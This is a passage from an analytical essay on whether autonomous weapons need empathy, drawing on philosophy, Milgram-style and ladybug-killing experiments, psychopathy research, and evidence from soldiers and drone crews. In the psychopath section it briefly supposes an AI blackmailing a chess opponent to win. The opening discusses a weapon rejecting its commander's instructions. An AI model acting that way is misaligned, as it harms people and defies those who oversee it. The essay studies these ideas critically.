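Armies would also hesitate to use a weapon that could really choose mercy. In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) distinguishes weapons that act unsupervised but remain bound by their programming from a truly autonomous AI, which could reflect on its instructions and reject them. He thinks a truly autonomous AI would be too unpredictable for military use. But a weapon would need that autonomy to spare a lawful target out of concern for him, against its commander's wishes. So even if machines can feel empathy, armies are unlikely to use those machines as weapons.

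### What empathy costs

Perry's (2023) reason in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* has more to do with effort than with bodies. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024), including Perry, explain in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* that listening to someone in distress takes time and emotional effort, both of which are limited. A friend who listens for an hour shows that you matter to her, because she could have given that hour to somebody else. A chatbot gives up nothing by responding, and would respond just as warmly to anyone.

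Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, reply that a parent's empathy is valuable even if the child doubts that it is genuine, so the recipient's attitude cannot determine whether empathy is valuable. They also cite research by Hasson and colleagues, in which people who learned to think of empathy as unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug a member of another group. Someone who received such a hug would hardly call it fake on learning that the hugger thought of empathy this way. Finally, Tagesson and Stenseke imagine algorithms that care more for their own user than for anyone else.

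The second reply seems weaker than the first, because a hug takes time and some courage whatever the hugger believes about empathy. The third shows how a machine could have favourites, but not how it could give something up for them. A drone might use the last of its battery circling a man to see whether he was wounded, but this would be a sacrifice only if running out of power mattered to the drone. The argument from sacrifice therefore depends on the argument from vulnerability.

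Perry's argument explains why someone might value a friend's sympathy more than a chatbot's. It does not show that empathy must take effort to be felt, and it gives no reason to think that a machine cannot behave as an empathic person would. Effortless empathy could even be an advantage in war. Rubin and colleagues attribute the partiality of human empathy partly to the effort it takes, so empathy that took no effort might extend to enemy soldiers too.

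The risk a person accepts to spare an enemy matters to mercy, as it did at Anzio. A weapon cannot accept danger for an enemy's sake, and the officers who program it to hold fire may not be the people endangered when it does.

### Moral judgement without emotion

Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn claim in *The Morality of Autonomous Robots* (2013) that a machine has no feelings about the seriousness of killing and can only mimic moral action. Wilson, a lecturer in law, also considers emotion indispensable to moral judgement in war. She thinks empathy and caution help soldiers when it is hard to tell who is a civilian or how much harm would be excessive. She accepts that emotion also leads to revenge killings, but she doubts that machines would be any more predictable than people, because many AI systems reach their outputs in ways nobody can fully explain.

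If Johnson and Axinn are right, no programmed machine could make a moral judgement, even one that mimicked a good soldier perfectly and spared all the same people. Their claim therefore supports only an in-principle argument. Wilson's claim is also about outcomes, because she expects people and machines without emotion to be worse at difficult decisions. Evidence could show that she is wrong about a particular machine, even one that felt nothing.

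A famous case that Nerantzi retells seems to support her. Elliot, a patient of Damasio's, had been a successful businessman until a tumour and surgery damaged his frontal lobe. Afterwards he was emotionally numb, took foolish risks and could hardly choose a date for a doctor's appointment. Damasio suspected that without feeling, Elliot could not assign different values to his options.

The case is good evidence about how humans decide, but a chess program also has to assign different values to its options, and it does so without feeling or indecision. Wilson could reply that chess has an agreed way of winning, whereas nobody can write a formula for how many civilian deaths a bridge is worth. That is true, but then the problem is a lack of agreed values, which adding an emotion would not obviously supply.

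Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello make a narrower argument in their chapter *Robotic Warfare* (2012). When insurgents dress like civilians, a soldier has to work out what people intend, partly by using his own emotions as a guide to theirs. A machine without emotions has no such guide. *Losing Humanity*, which relies on their argument, gives the example of a frightened mother who runs towards a soldier to stop her children playing with toy guns. A soldier may recognise her fear, whereas a weapon may detect two armed people and a third charging at it.

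Guarini and Bello's argument matters most to anyone who would be satisfied with functional empathy, because a weapon that misread the mother would kill her. But it depends on the claim that using one's own feelings is the only good way to read other people's, which is probably false. An experienced vet can tell that a plastic bag is frightening a horse without ever having been frightened by one. Similarly, the weapon needs a good model of how frightened mothers behave, but it doesn't need to feel fear to have one.

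Rubin and colleagues expect AI to match or surpass people at recognising emotional states in the near future. This does not refute Guarini and Bello's objection as it applies to present weapons, because inferring why someone is running through smoke is much harder than recognising fear in a clear picture of a face. But it makes the objection a technical one, which better machines could overcome without feeling anything.

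### The comparison with psychopaths

A machine that could read the mother's fear perfectly might still not care about it. Montemayor and colleagues warn that AI with cognitive but not emotional empathy could resemble a psychopath. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh made a similar comparison in *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, written around 2011. He argued that robots without emotions would only follow rules, and that such military robots would be a great moral threat.

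Nerantzi compares AI agents with the "subclinical" psychopath, who is cold and manipulative but controlled enough to keep a good job. Both can choose effective means to their goals without being restrained by guilt or compassion. An AI told to win at chess, for example, might blackmail its opponent if nobody had ruled this out. But the two also differ considerably. The psychopath is conscious, chooses his own goals, and lacks feelings that human beings normally have. The AI agent gets its goals from people and was never able to feel anything.

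The difference in goals matters especially for weapons. A psychopath breaks a rule when he expects to gain. A weapon with no interests of its own would not do that, but it may complete its mission in a way that its rules fail to forbid. Careful programming and testing might reduce that danger, whereas a psychopath could understand the rules perfectly and still ignore them.

Coeckelbergh answers the charge that artificial emotion is a fraud by arguing that nobody can look inside another person to check that their feelings are real. We have to presume that other people are not deceiving us, and we can test this only by how they appear. He concludes that we should ask whether an emotional response is appropriate to the situation, and that we may one day stop asking whether it is authentic. If he is right, a robot could meet the standard we apply to one another.

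The reply is right that we rely on appearances, but appearances are better evidence about people than about machines. When a man winces, we have good reason to think he is in pain, because he has a body like ours and we wince when we are hurt. The philosopher Jonathan Birch points out in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025) that AI systems trained on enormous amounts of human writing can imitate the signs of feeling whether or not they feel anything. The signs can mislead us about people too, as psychopaths show.

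An appearance of emotion is also of little use to a target who never sees the weapon. If military robots are dangerous because they follow rules without emotion, appearing to have emotions will make them safer only if whatever produces the appearance also affects when they fire. Coeckelbergh's reply therefore supports functional empathy only if an "appropriate response" includes holding fire. It leaves open whether any machine feels empathy, because he proposes that we stop using that as the test.

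### What psychopathy research shows

How well psychopaths follow rules affects what we can learn about machines from the comparison. The psychologist James Blair found in the 1990s that psychopathic offenders had trouble distinguishing moral wrongs, such as hurting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Nerantzi reports that when Blair asked why it was wrong to hit a child, some answered that it was not socially acceptable. Blair's work suggests that a rule against cruelty seems like a rule of etiquette to people who lack affective empathy.

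Later work has made the evidence that psychopaths cannot tell right from wrong look weaker than it once did. Prisoners may call every offence serious because they want to seem reformed. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove that incentive by telling more than a hundred offenders in advance how many of the acts on a list were moral wrongs. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders sorted the list, although some individual traits did. The philosopher Heidi Maibom, whom Nerantzi cites, argues that it is possible to understand morality deeply without empathy.

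People can know the rules and still break them, and offenders with high psychopathy scores do commit more violence. The standard checklist measures two broad groups of traits. The first covers shallow emotion, lack of remorse and manipulation, and the second covers impulsiveness, irresponsibility and a history of antisocial behaviour. But in a 2010 meta-analysis of studies covering more than 10,000 people, Patrick Kennealy and colleagues found that the second group accounted for most of the checklist's power to predict violence, and the first added little.

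This evidence is mildly encouraging for defenders of autonomous weapons, since a machine lacks affective empathy, as the psychopath does, but need not be impulsive. The evidence is limited, because past misconduct unsurprisingly predicts future misconduct, and none of these offenders was deciding whether to kill lawfully in a war. It still counts against the assumption that anything without affective empathy must be violent.

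The comparison with a psychopath is more worrying where the rules permit killing. Neither a psychopath who obeyed the laws of war perfectly nor a weapon that felt nothing would have had a reason of conscience to spare the German at Anzio.

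## Laboratory experiments on empathy, distance and harm

The outcome argument depends on the assumption that people who feel for a victim are less willing to harm him. Many critics of autonomous weapons also assume that distance and machinery weaken that feeling. Psychologists cannot let volunteers kill people, so they have tested both assumptions with fake electric shocks, rubber knives and ladybugs.

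### Bringing the victim closer

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, began his obedience experiments in 1961. Each volunteer thought he was helping with a study of punishment and memory. As the "teacher", he had to press a switch that supposedly shocked a "learner" for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor who received no shocks. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter told him to go on.

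Milgram varied how close the learner was to the teacher across four conditions. When the learner sat in another room and did not cry out, 26 of 40 men gave shocks up to 450 volts. When the men could hear him scream, 25 of 40 did. The number fell to 16 when the learner sat in the same room, and to 12 when the teacher had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, confirmed these results from Milgram's handwritten data sheets.

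The screams seem to have made no difference, which is surprising if pity held people back. One explanation is that the men in the first group already knew something was wrong because, as W. W. Norton's *Obedience to Authority* notes, the learner pounded on the wall after 300 volts. According to Scientific American, almost everyone went to the end in a pilot version in which he gave no response. The difference between 16 and 12 could easily be chance in groups this small, so most of the evidence that closeness mattered comes from moving the learner into the room.

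Haslam and colleagues also pooled 21 of Milgram's conditions, covering 740 people. Closeness was still associated with refusal after they allowed for thirteen other features of the experiments. One of those features was whether the volunteer pressed the switch. When somebody else pressed it and the volunteer only read out the words, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. An officer who activates an autonomous weapon also leaves the last step to something else, although the officer starts the attack and the volunteer only assisted.

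In another condition, the learner was again behind a wall but nobody told the volunteers to raise the voltage, and only 1 of 40 went to 450 volts. So people can be very reluctant to hurt someone they cannot see, and closeness may matter mainly when an authority is pushing them to go on.

These numbers don't measure empathy, because a participant sitting near the victim may stop out of pity, embarrassment or fear of being hit. When the psychologist Jerry Burger partly repeated the experiment in 2009, he gave volunteers a questionnaire that measured compassion. The more compassionate volunteers showed reluctance earlier, but they were no more likely to refuse. This fits Milgram's view, in *The Perils of Obedience*, that the impulse to obey can override sympathy.

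The experiments also had serious flaws. Many volunteers doubted that the shocks were real, and recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his script to get them to continue. If doubt was more common when the learner was out of sight, the results would overstate the effect of distance. Milgram also ran the conditions one after another, so they may have differed in ways he did not intend.

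In *Obedience to authority as a function of the physical proximity*, Doliński and Grzyb (2024) avoided this last problem by randomly assigning 160 people to four arrangements of the rooms. SWPS University's *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* reports that people obeyed more when the experimenter was nearby. For ethical reasons the researchers stopped at 150 volts, so they did not test obedience at the later stages, where Milgram's learner seemed to be in danger.

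Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, used virtual reality to avoid the ethical problem. The learner was a computer-generated woman, and all 34 volunteers knew she was not real. Of the 23 who saw and heard her, 6 stopped before the last shock, and 12 said they had wanted to. Two tried to help her by emphasising the correct answers when they read out the words. All 11 who communicated with her by text gave every shock, and only one had thought of stopping.

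With so few people, the difference in how many actually stopped could be chance, and three of the six who stopped did so only one shock early. The woman on the screen also protested, while the woman behind the text did not, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of seeing her and hearing her object. It does show that signs of suffering can upset people who are certain that nobody is suffering, which suggests that being upset is a poor guide to whether anyone is.

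### An aversion to the act itself

Slote predicts that a person with fully developed empathy recoils more from causing harm than from allowing it. *Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) tested whether concern for the victim explains such a recoil. The researchers asked some of their 108 volunteers to carry out five attacks that everyone knew were pretend. These volunteers hit an experimenter's padded shin with a hammer, smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica handgun in the experimenter's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things, and a third made similar but harmless movements, such as slicing a cardboard loaf.

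The researchers measured how much the volunteers' blood vessels tightened, a sign of stress. On their scale, people about to attack showed an average rise of 75, compared with 34 for people about to watch and 29 for people about to make a harmless movement. Yet the attackers and the watchers reported feeling equally bad afterwards.

Cushman and colleagues reason that if only the thought of a suffering victim upset people, watching should have been as stressful as attacking. They conclude that people are averse to the act itself, as well as concerned for the person it harms. They suspect that empathy helps to create this aversion. A child who hits someone and sees them cry comes to dislike hitting, and later finds the movement alone upsetting. They also acknowledge that concern for victims may matter more when the harm is real.

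The measurements have weaknesses, since the researchers had to exclude 33 people, mostly because of faulty equipment or implausible readings. But the result supports Blum's suspicion that the recoil Slote describes is about one's own part in the harm rather than the victim. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) studied the question with questionnaires and found that people's dislike of violent actions predicted their moral judgements better than their distress at others' suffering did.

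A soldier who cannot bring himself to use a bayonet may therefore be averse to the act of stabbing rather than concerned for his enemy. If so, his reluctance could save his enemy's life, but it would not be mercy. Cushman and colleagues point out that pressing a button to release a bomb does not look or feel violent, so it may not trigger the aversion. The same applies to activating an autonomous weapon. On this evidence, technology can easily remove a restraint on killing without changing how much anyone cares about the victim.

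### Killing ladybugs by remote control

Researchers can use insects to study an act that people believe is lethal. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (2023) points out that killing a bug is irreversible, unlike giving someone a shock, but far less distressing for a volunteer than torturing a person.

In 2017 the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and colleagues asked 317 students to test a machine that supposedly ground up ladybugs but actually killed none. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, each student received ten ladybugs in plastic capsules and was told to kill at least two, but could kill all ten. Some sat two feet from the machine, while others operated it from another room and watched over a video link.

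The students in the other room killed more. It made no significant difference whether they believed the machine was nearby or on the other side of the country. According to CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), Rutchick had the idea for the experiment while reading about drones.

*Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 205 students, and Rutchick was again one of the researchers. Students near the machine killed an average of 6.4 ladybugs and remote students killed 7.0, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The remote students felt less bad about it, averaging 5.1 on a nine-point scale of negative feeling, compared with 5.9 for the others. The 2017 study had found a clear difference in killing but not in feeling.

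This is a weak replication. Both differences were in the same direction in both experiments. The second experiment was large enough to detect a moderate effect but would probably have missed a small one. If distance makes people kill more ladybugs, the effect is probably small.

Katz and colleagues also report that students who felt less bad killed more ladybugs, and they suggest that distance increases killing by making people feel less bad about it. But the students described their feelings only after they had finished, when those who had killed many had a reason to tell themselves that it was not so bad. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish whether the weaker feelings came before the killing or after it.

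How people think about the victim may matter as much as where the victim is. In *The Role of Target "Humanness" on Killing* (Webber, 2014), volunteers killed more insects, and felt less guilty, when the experiment encouraged them to see the insects as unlike people. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024) studied a situation closer to war. In five experiments, they asked 2,204 people about a pilot who could bomb a dangerous enemy target only by also killing a bystander. Few people approved of the bombing if the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many approved if the pilot did not know who the bystander was.

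That result is relevant to autonomous weapons, whose users often cannot know whom they will hit. It does not necessarily reflect a lack of empathy, because someone who cares deeply about civilians could still take into account that an unknown person near an enemy target might be an enemy. It would be worrying, however, if an officer approved more strikes because he had avoided finding out who was there.

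### Rivals and friends

How much empathy people feel depends greatly on who is suffering. In *Their pain gives us pleasure*, Mina Cikara, Emile Bruneau and colleagues (2014) divided volunteers into competing teams and described good and bad luck unrelated to the competition. People felt less empathy for rivals than for teammates. They also took some pleasure in rivals' bad luck and were somewhat displeased by their good luck.

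Comparisons with people who belonged to neither team suggested that dislike of the rivals explained more of the gap than special warmth towards teammates did. The gap remained even when volunteers learned that the other team had fallen behind and was no longer a threat. It shrank when the researchers made the teams seem less like unified groups. Armies make their own units more unified, for good military reasons, and uniforms also make the enemy look like a unified group.

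These teams had existed for minutes, and nobody could harm anyone. In 2017 Bruneau, Cikara and Rebecca Saxe studied real groups, asking Americans about Arabs, Hungarians about refugees and Greeks about Germans. People were less willing to see the other group harmed if they had more empathy for it, and more willing if they had more empathy for their own group. The difference between these two levels of empathy predicted their willingness better than a general tendency to feel compassion did. *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) links support for violence between groups to an open belief that the other side is less than human.

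These studies measured attitudes, so they cannot show how anyone would act in combat. But they are evidence against the simple claim that an army with more empathy would kill less. The effect would depend on whether soldiers felt the extra empathy for the enemy or for their friends.

*Empathy, Target Distress, and Neurohormone Genes Interact to Predict Aggression for Others* (Buffone and Poulin, 2014) reports an experiment in which volunteers' empathy for one person seemed to lead them to hurt someone else. According to The Week's *This is the dark side of empathy*, the researchers told 162 students about a fellow student with money troubles, who was either very distressed or fairly untroubled. This student was about to compete with another in a maths test for $20. The volunteers then decided, supposedly for a different study, how much painful hot sauce the competitor, who had done nothing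 wrong, would have to eat before the test. They assigned more when they felt empathy for the needy student and he was distressed.

The result is more fragile than retellings suggest. The effect depended on which variants of two genes a volunteer had, and small studies of single gene variants have often failed to replicate. Farsides (2015) criticizes a second study in the same paper, about confrontations people had actually had. He points out that its main result, a link between aggression and the combination of empathy and distress, had a p-value of .09, which does not meet the usual standard for significance. He also doubts that the data fit the pattern Buffone and Poulin had predicted.

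An older experiment supports a similar point without involving genes. In 1995 Daniel Batson and colleagues told volunteers about Sheri, a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment, and let them move her ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer. About a third of the volunteers who had tried to remain objective moved her, compared with almost three quarters of those who had imagined how she felt. The second group did so because they had not imagined how the other children felt, not because they were cruel.

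A soldier who has watched a friend bleed may be in the same position as the students in the hot sauce experiment, except that he has a gun and blames the enemy.

### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom drew on findings like these in his book *Against Empathy* (2016). He uses "empathy" to mean affective empathy, which he compares to a spotlight that shows one person brightly and leaves the rest in the dark. Empathy favours people who are nearby, attractive or similar to us, and it is no stronger for a thousand victims than for one. It can also make people violent, since leaders who want a war often begin by describing what the enemy has done to someone innocent.

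Bloom thinks we should rely on compassion and on reasoning about what would help, rather than become indifferent. A doctor who panicked along with her patient, for example, would be a worse doctor. He cites a 2014 review by David Vachon and colleagues, which combined 106 results and found that people's empathy scores explained only about 1% of the differences in how aggressive they were.

Some of his evidence comes from experiments by Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues. They trained volunteers to share the feelings of people in distressing films, and the volunteers felt worse. The researchers then trained the same volunteers in compassion, using meditation exercises that cultivate goodwill, and the volunteers felt better while watching similar films. This suggests that the two states are different, although none of the volunteers had to decide whether to harm anyone.

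Much of Bloom's evidence against empathy seems to be about compassion, which is a problem for his argument. The University at Buffalo's *Can love make us mean?* (2014) describes the feelings in Buffone and Poulin's research as warmth, tenderness and sympathy, all of which a person can have without sharing anyone's pain. Batson likewise uses "empathy" to mean concern for someone in need. If concern for Sheri made people treat other sick children unfairly, replacing shared feeling with compassion would not prevent that unfairness.

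Compassion also does not reliably increase with the number of people in need. In 2011 Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne found that people felt less compassion for eight children than for one, but only if they expected the researchers to ask them for help. They seemed to be protecting themselves from a feeling that might lead to a sacrifice. Bloom can answer that compassion should be combined with reasoning, which can take numbers into account. That is sensible advice, but good decisions would then depend largely on the reasoning.

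Other psychologists think Bloom treats the limits of empathy as more fixed than they are. Jamil Zaki argues that people often choose whether to empathise. He reported in 2014, with Karina Schumann and Carol Dweck, that people who believed empathy can grow made more effort to understand someone whose views they opposed, and listened for longer to someone of another race. An army could presumably encourage that belief, but it is unclear whether it would still have an effect during a firefight.

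Another reply is that people may need affective empathy to become compassionate, as Hoffman's account of childhood suggests. Adults might then need less of it than children do. This would be compatible with most of what Bloom says about adults, but not with the idea that people could have become compassionate without it.

Bloom's argument only partly supports the case for autonomous weapons, though it sometimes appeals to their defenders because a machine lacks the empathy he likens to a spotlight. If he is right, little is lost when a weapon cannot share a frightened man's fear. But he still thinks people should care what happens to the man, so a weapon that lacked both shared feeling and concern would also fail his standard, unless good rules could substitute for compassion.

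### From students to soldiers

Few experiments of this kind have involved soldiers. Emilie Caspar and colleagues have come closest to the military case, because their volunteers give another person real but mild shocks in return for small sums of money. In a 2020 study, civilian volunteers sometimes chose freely whether to give a shock and sometimes followed an order. When they were obeying, they rated the shocks as less painful, although they knew the strength was the same, and brain regions associated with empathy responded less. In a separate study, Caspar's group found that military personnel's sense of having caused the shock varied with their rank and experience. People of different ranks may have differed before they joined up, so we cannot tell from this comparison what effect training had.

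Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of distance. Katz and colleagues changed where the students sat and kept almost everything else the same, so any difference in feeling beyond chance had to come from the seating. Wars do not allow such comparisons, because a drone pilot and an infantryman differ in danger, sleep, training and the kind of person who volunteers for each job, as well as in distance from the target. If distance dulls feeling in the laboratory, it is reasonable to suspect that it tends to do so elsewhere.

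The size of the effect is much less certain. The extra 0.6 of a ladybug may be due to chance, and it cannot be converted into a number of soldiers or civilians. Training might shrink the effect, because armies rehearse firing until it takes little thought, or fear might outweigh it. But even a small effect could matter in a war with many thousands of decisions to fire.

Another difficulty is that Milgram's learner was a harmless stranger, ladybugs threaten nobody, and the volunteers were in no danger. These experiments are therefore most relevant to the killing of people who should not die, such as a prisoner or a farmer mistaken for a fighter. They are much less relevant to mercy towards a lawful target, because a soldier who spares an armed enemy does so despite a good reason to shoot, while the students had no good reason to kill more than two ladybugs.

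The remote students also resembled drone operators more than users of autonomous weapons, because they watched each insect go into the grinder and decided each time whether to continue. In a test closer to the use of autonomous weapons, students would choose a rule for which of several kinds of insect on the conveyor belt to kill, then leave the room before the machine started.

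## What soldiers, drone crews and AI-assisted targeting show

The claim that compassion protects civilians in war has stronger and weaker versions. Human Rights Watch (2012) listed compassion among the non-legal checks on killing civilians, and in a later report, which Heller quotes, it called compassion "a key safeguard". In 2018 it argued that people treat each other humanely because they feel compassion, and that most people have an innate resistance to killing. Its 2025 report, which Common Dreams quotes, makes the more modest claim that compassion can generate restraint. That claim is certainly true, but whether the others are true depends on how soldiers usually behave.

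During the My Lai massacre in 1968, Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, saw infantrymen killing villagers. He landed between the soldiers and villagers hiding in a bunker, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and got other helicopters to fly about a dozen people to safety. Some soldiers on the ground had refused to shoot, but their comrades killed several hundred people.

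Heller thinks that anyone who counts soldiers like Thompson must also count those who show no compassion. He cites the Early Warning Project, which lists 20 conflict locations where armed groups intentionally kill more than 1,000 civilians a year, and infers that soldiers are far more likely to carry out an illegal order than to disobey it. The inference is shaky because the list only covers places where killings happened, and an order that every soldier refuses may leave no trace. But the list shows that soldiers' compassion often fails to protect civilians.

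Human Rights Watch also fears losing the check that soldiers provide when they refuse to fire on their own people. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it into Beijing against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him and the army went in, so his refusal did not protect the protesters. Refusal is a stronger check when too many soldiers refuse for a ruler to replace them, and autonomous weapons could remove that check. Xu reportedly argued that the problem was political and needed a political solution, so it is not clear that he acted from compassion.

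### Marshall and the soldiers who did not fire

The best-known evidence that people have an innate resistance to killing strong enough to affect how soldiers use their weapons comes from S.L.A. Marshall, a journalist and US Army historian. He interviewed infantry companies soon after they had fought in the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947) he claimed that only about 15% of the men fired at the enemy in an average action, and no more than about 25% even in the best companies. He thought a normal man has an inner resistance to killing, usually without knowing it, and will not kill if he can avoid the responsibility. He did not think the men who held their fire were cowards, since they stayed where the enemy could kill them.

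Marshall probably never had the data for these percentages. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller found no sign in Marshall's surviving notebooks that Marshall had collected statistics on firing. An officer who had accompanied Marshall to many of the interviews did not remember him asking who had fired. Marshall also gave inconsistent totals for the number of companies he had interviewed. Another historian, Robert Engen, later studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had filled in during the same war. The officers complained more about men who fired too much than about men who did not fire.

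Even accurate percentages would not have measured compassion. A rifleman may hold his fire because he sees nobody to shoot at, or because a muzzle flash would reveal his position.

Marshall reported that more than half of the men fired in Korea, and the usual figure for Vietnam is 90% or more. Dave Grossman, a former army officer who taught psychology at West Point, argued in *On Killing* (1995) that better training explained the rise. Recruits learned to shoot at man-shaped targets that popped up and fell when hit, instead of round ones, until they fired without thinking. If he is right, armies can train away much of the resistance to killing that Human Rights Watch relies on. But the rise is measured from Marshall's earlier figure of 15%, and if he guessed that figure, there may have been little rise to explain.

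The 90% figure for Vietnam that Heller cites comes from a chapter by Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Jeroen van den Hoven in *Robot Ethics* (2012). It counts all men who fired, including any who shot into a line of trees without trying to hit anybody. It is therefore poor evidence that reluctance to kill is rare, though Marshall's figure is no evidence that it is common either. Both figures also concern fire at enemy combatants, whereas Human Rights Watch calls compassion a safeguard for civilians.

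### American troops and civilians in Iraq

Better evidence on civilians comes from Iraq. In 2006 a US Army mental health team anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines there, and for the first time asked about ethics. Harben (2007) explains in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* that commanders had requested the ethics questions to improve training.

According to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. 17% of each group thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents, according to a summary by Human Rights First, an American advocacy group. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that 41% of soldiers and 44% of Marines would allow torture to save a comrade's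 life.

Soldiers do not always act on attitudes like these. Major General Gale Pollock, then the army's acting surgeon general, said that with good leadership, people who have a bad thought do not act on it. But in the same survey, 10% of the troops admitted mistreating non-combatants or damaging property needlessly. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives a higher count from a later analysis of the soldiers' answers, with 13% admitting needless damage and 6% admitting hitting or kicking a non-combatant without need.

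More than half of the soldiers did not agree that civilians deserve respect, yet 94% did not report hitting anyone. Unless they were lying, something other than respect must have restrained many of them. It could have been compassion, since people can pity someone they do not respect. It could also have been discipline, fear of punishment or lack of opportunity, as soldiers who seldom left their base met few civilians.

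A second survey in 2007 gave similar results, and the general commanding the division south of Baghdad ordered ethics training for all his troops. Officers and sergeants at each level taught those below them until the training reached everyone. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, small groups watched clips from war films and discussed them with their leader, who had a script. One clip, from *Platoon*, showed soldiers searching a village just after a fight, and leaders used it to discuss how to handle stress and how much force was excessive.

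Warner and colleagues compared answers from 397 soldiers in one brigade before the training with answers from 421 soldiers in the same brigade three to four months after it.

| Soldiers who said that they | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| had insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| had damaged property without need | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| had hit or kicked a non-combatant without need | 6.1% | 3.3% |
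| would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for hitting and kicking, which could be due to chance.

The study had no control group, so something else may have changed in the brigade between the surveys. Warner and colleagues answer that behaviour usually got worse the longer troops stayed in Iraq, which makes an improvement harder to explain without the training. A more serious problem is that soldiers learned from the training which answers their leaders wanted. The second survey was anonymous and came months later, but some soldiers may still have given those answers without changing their behaviour.

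If the improvement was real, compassion was probably not the main cause. The film clips may have aroused some pity, but the sessions also covered the laws of war, the rules of engagement, the army's values and what leaders expected. Warner and colleagues credit the leaders' discussions rather than the films. So instruction in rules, backed by authority, seems to have had some of the effect that Human Rights Watch attributes to feeling. This is mildly encouraging for people who would put the rules into a machine. The soldiers' answers were less encouraging, since more than a third still did not say they would report a comrade for killing an innocent person.

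Once the researchers allowed for other differences between soldiers, the amount of combat a soldier had seen predicted mistreatment, but post-traumatic stress disorder did not. All 28 soldiers who admitted in the second survey to damaging property needlessly or hitting someone had been in combat, though 28 is too few to separate several causes reliably. Warner and colleagues connect the finding with veterans' accounts of uncontrollable rage after losing a close friend, a reaction that laboratory experiments on empathy for one's own side would also lead us to expect. A machine would not feel that rage, but a comparison of soldiers with machines should not treat all soldiers as enraged, because even in this brigade most did not report mistreating anyone.

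### Killing through a camera

Distance from the victim seems to dull people's feelings slightly in laboratory studies. Heller assumes the effect is much larger in war, where he thinks drone operators see little more than smudges.

Many drone crews describe something different. A Predator or Reaper can circle for hours, so its crew may watch a man eat and play with his children before they kill him, and then stay to count the bodies. An infantryman rarely learns so much about his enemy. Brandon Bryant, a former US Air Force sensor operator, told *GQ* in 2013 about a man who lost a leg in a strike Bryant helped guide. The man's hot blood showed up bright on the infrared image, and Bryant watched him bleed until his body had cooled to the same colour as the ground. In another strike, Bryant thought he saw a child run behind the building just before the missile hit, and was told it was a dog.

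Psychologists use the term moral injury for the lasting harm that can follow when people do, fail to prevent or witness something that violates their deepest moral beliefs, as in such experiences. It typically involves guilt or shame. It differs from post-traumatic stress disorder, which people often develop after being in danger themselves, though one person can have both. In 2014 Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3% had symptoms severe enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder, a lower rate than most estimates for troops returning from Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2013 Jean Otto and Bryant Webber found that drone pilots received mental health diagnoses about as often as pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjusting for other differences between the two groups.

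These studies count against the popular picture of drone crews as either unfeeling gamers or men broken by guilt. They may underestimate moral injury, because trauma questionnaires measure shame poorly and pilots may fear that admitting a problem will hurt their careers. Bryant's distress did not save anyone. Guilt after a killing shows that the killer could feel for his victim and gives a reason to think he might refuse next time, but it does not prove that he will.

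Some defenders of autonomous weapons see this guilt as a reason to use them. Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, quoted in *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz 2023), argue that the weapons could relieve soldiers of the burden of killing and so spare them moral injury. That would benefit people like Bryant. But if the conscience that torments crews after a strike also restrains them before one, using the weapons would remove that restraint, and nobody knows how often conscience has this effect.

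Watching people closely does not guarantee that a crew will see them sympathetically. In February 2010 a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles through Afghanistan's Uruzgan province for several hours. According to a transcript obtained by the *Los Angeles Times*, analysts watching the same video reported possible children, and a crew member complained that the analysts were quicker to call out children than rifles. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles and killed as many as 23 civilians. The army's investigation blamed the crew's inaccurate and unprofessional reporting.

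McNeal would presumably classify these as deaths from misidentification, which Heller thinks compassion cannot prevent. Compassion might have prevented these, because a crew that badly wanted not to kill a child would have paid more attention when someone reported one. Fear can also distort what people see. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard after mistaking it for an attacking fighter. Heller notes that the ship's computer system, which had no feelings, correctly showed the airliner climbing, and that its frightened operators ignored the information.

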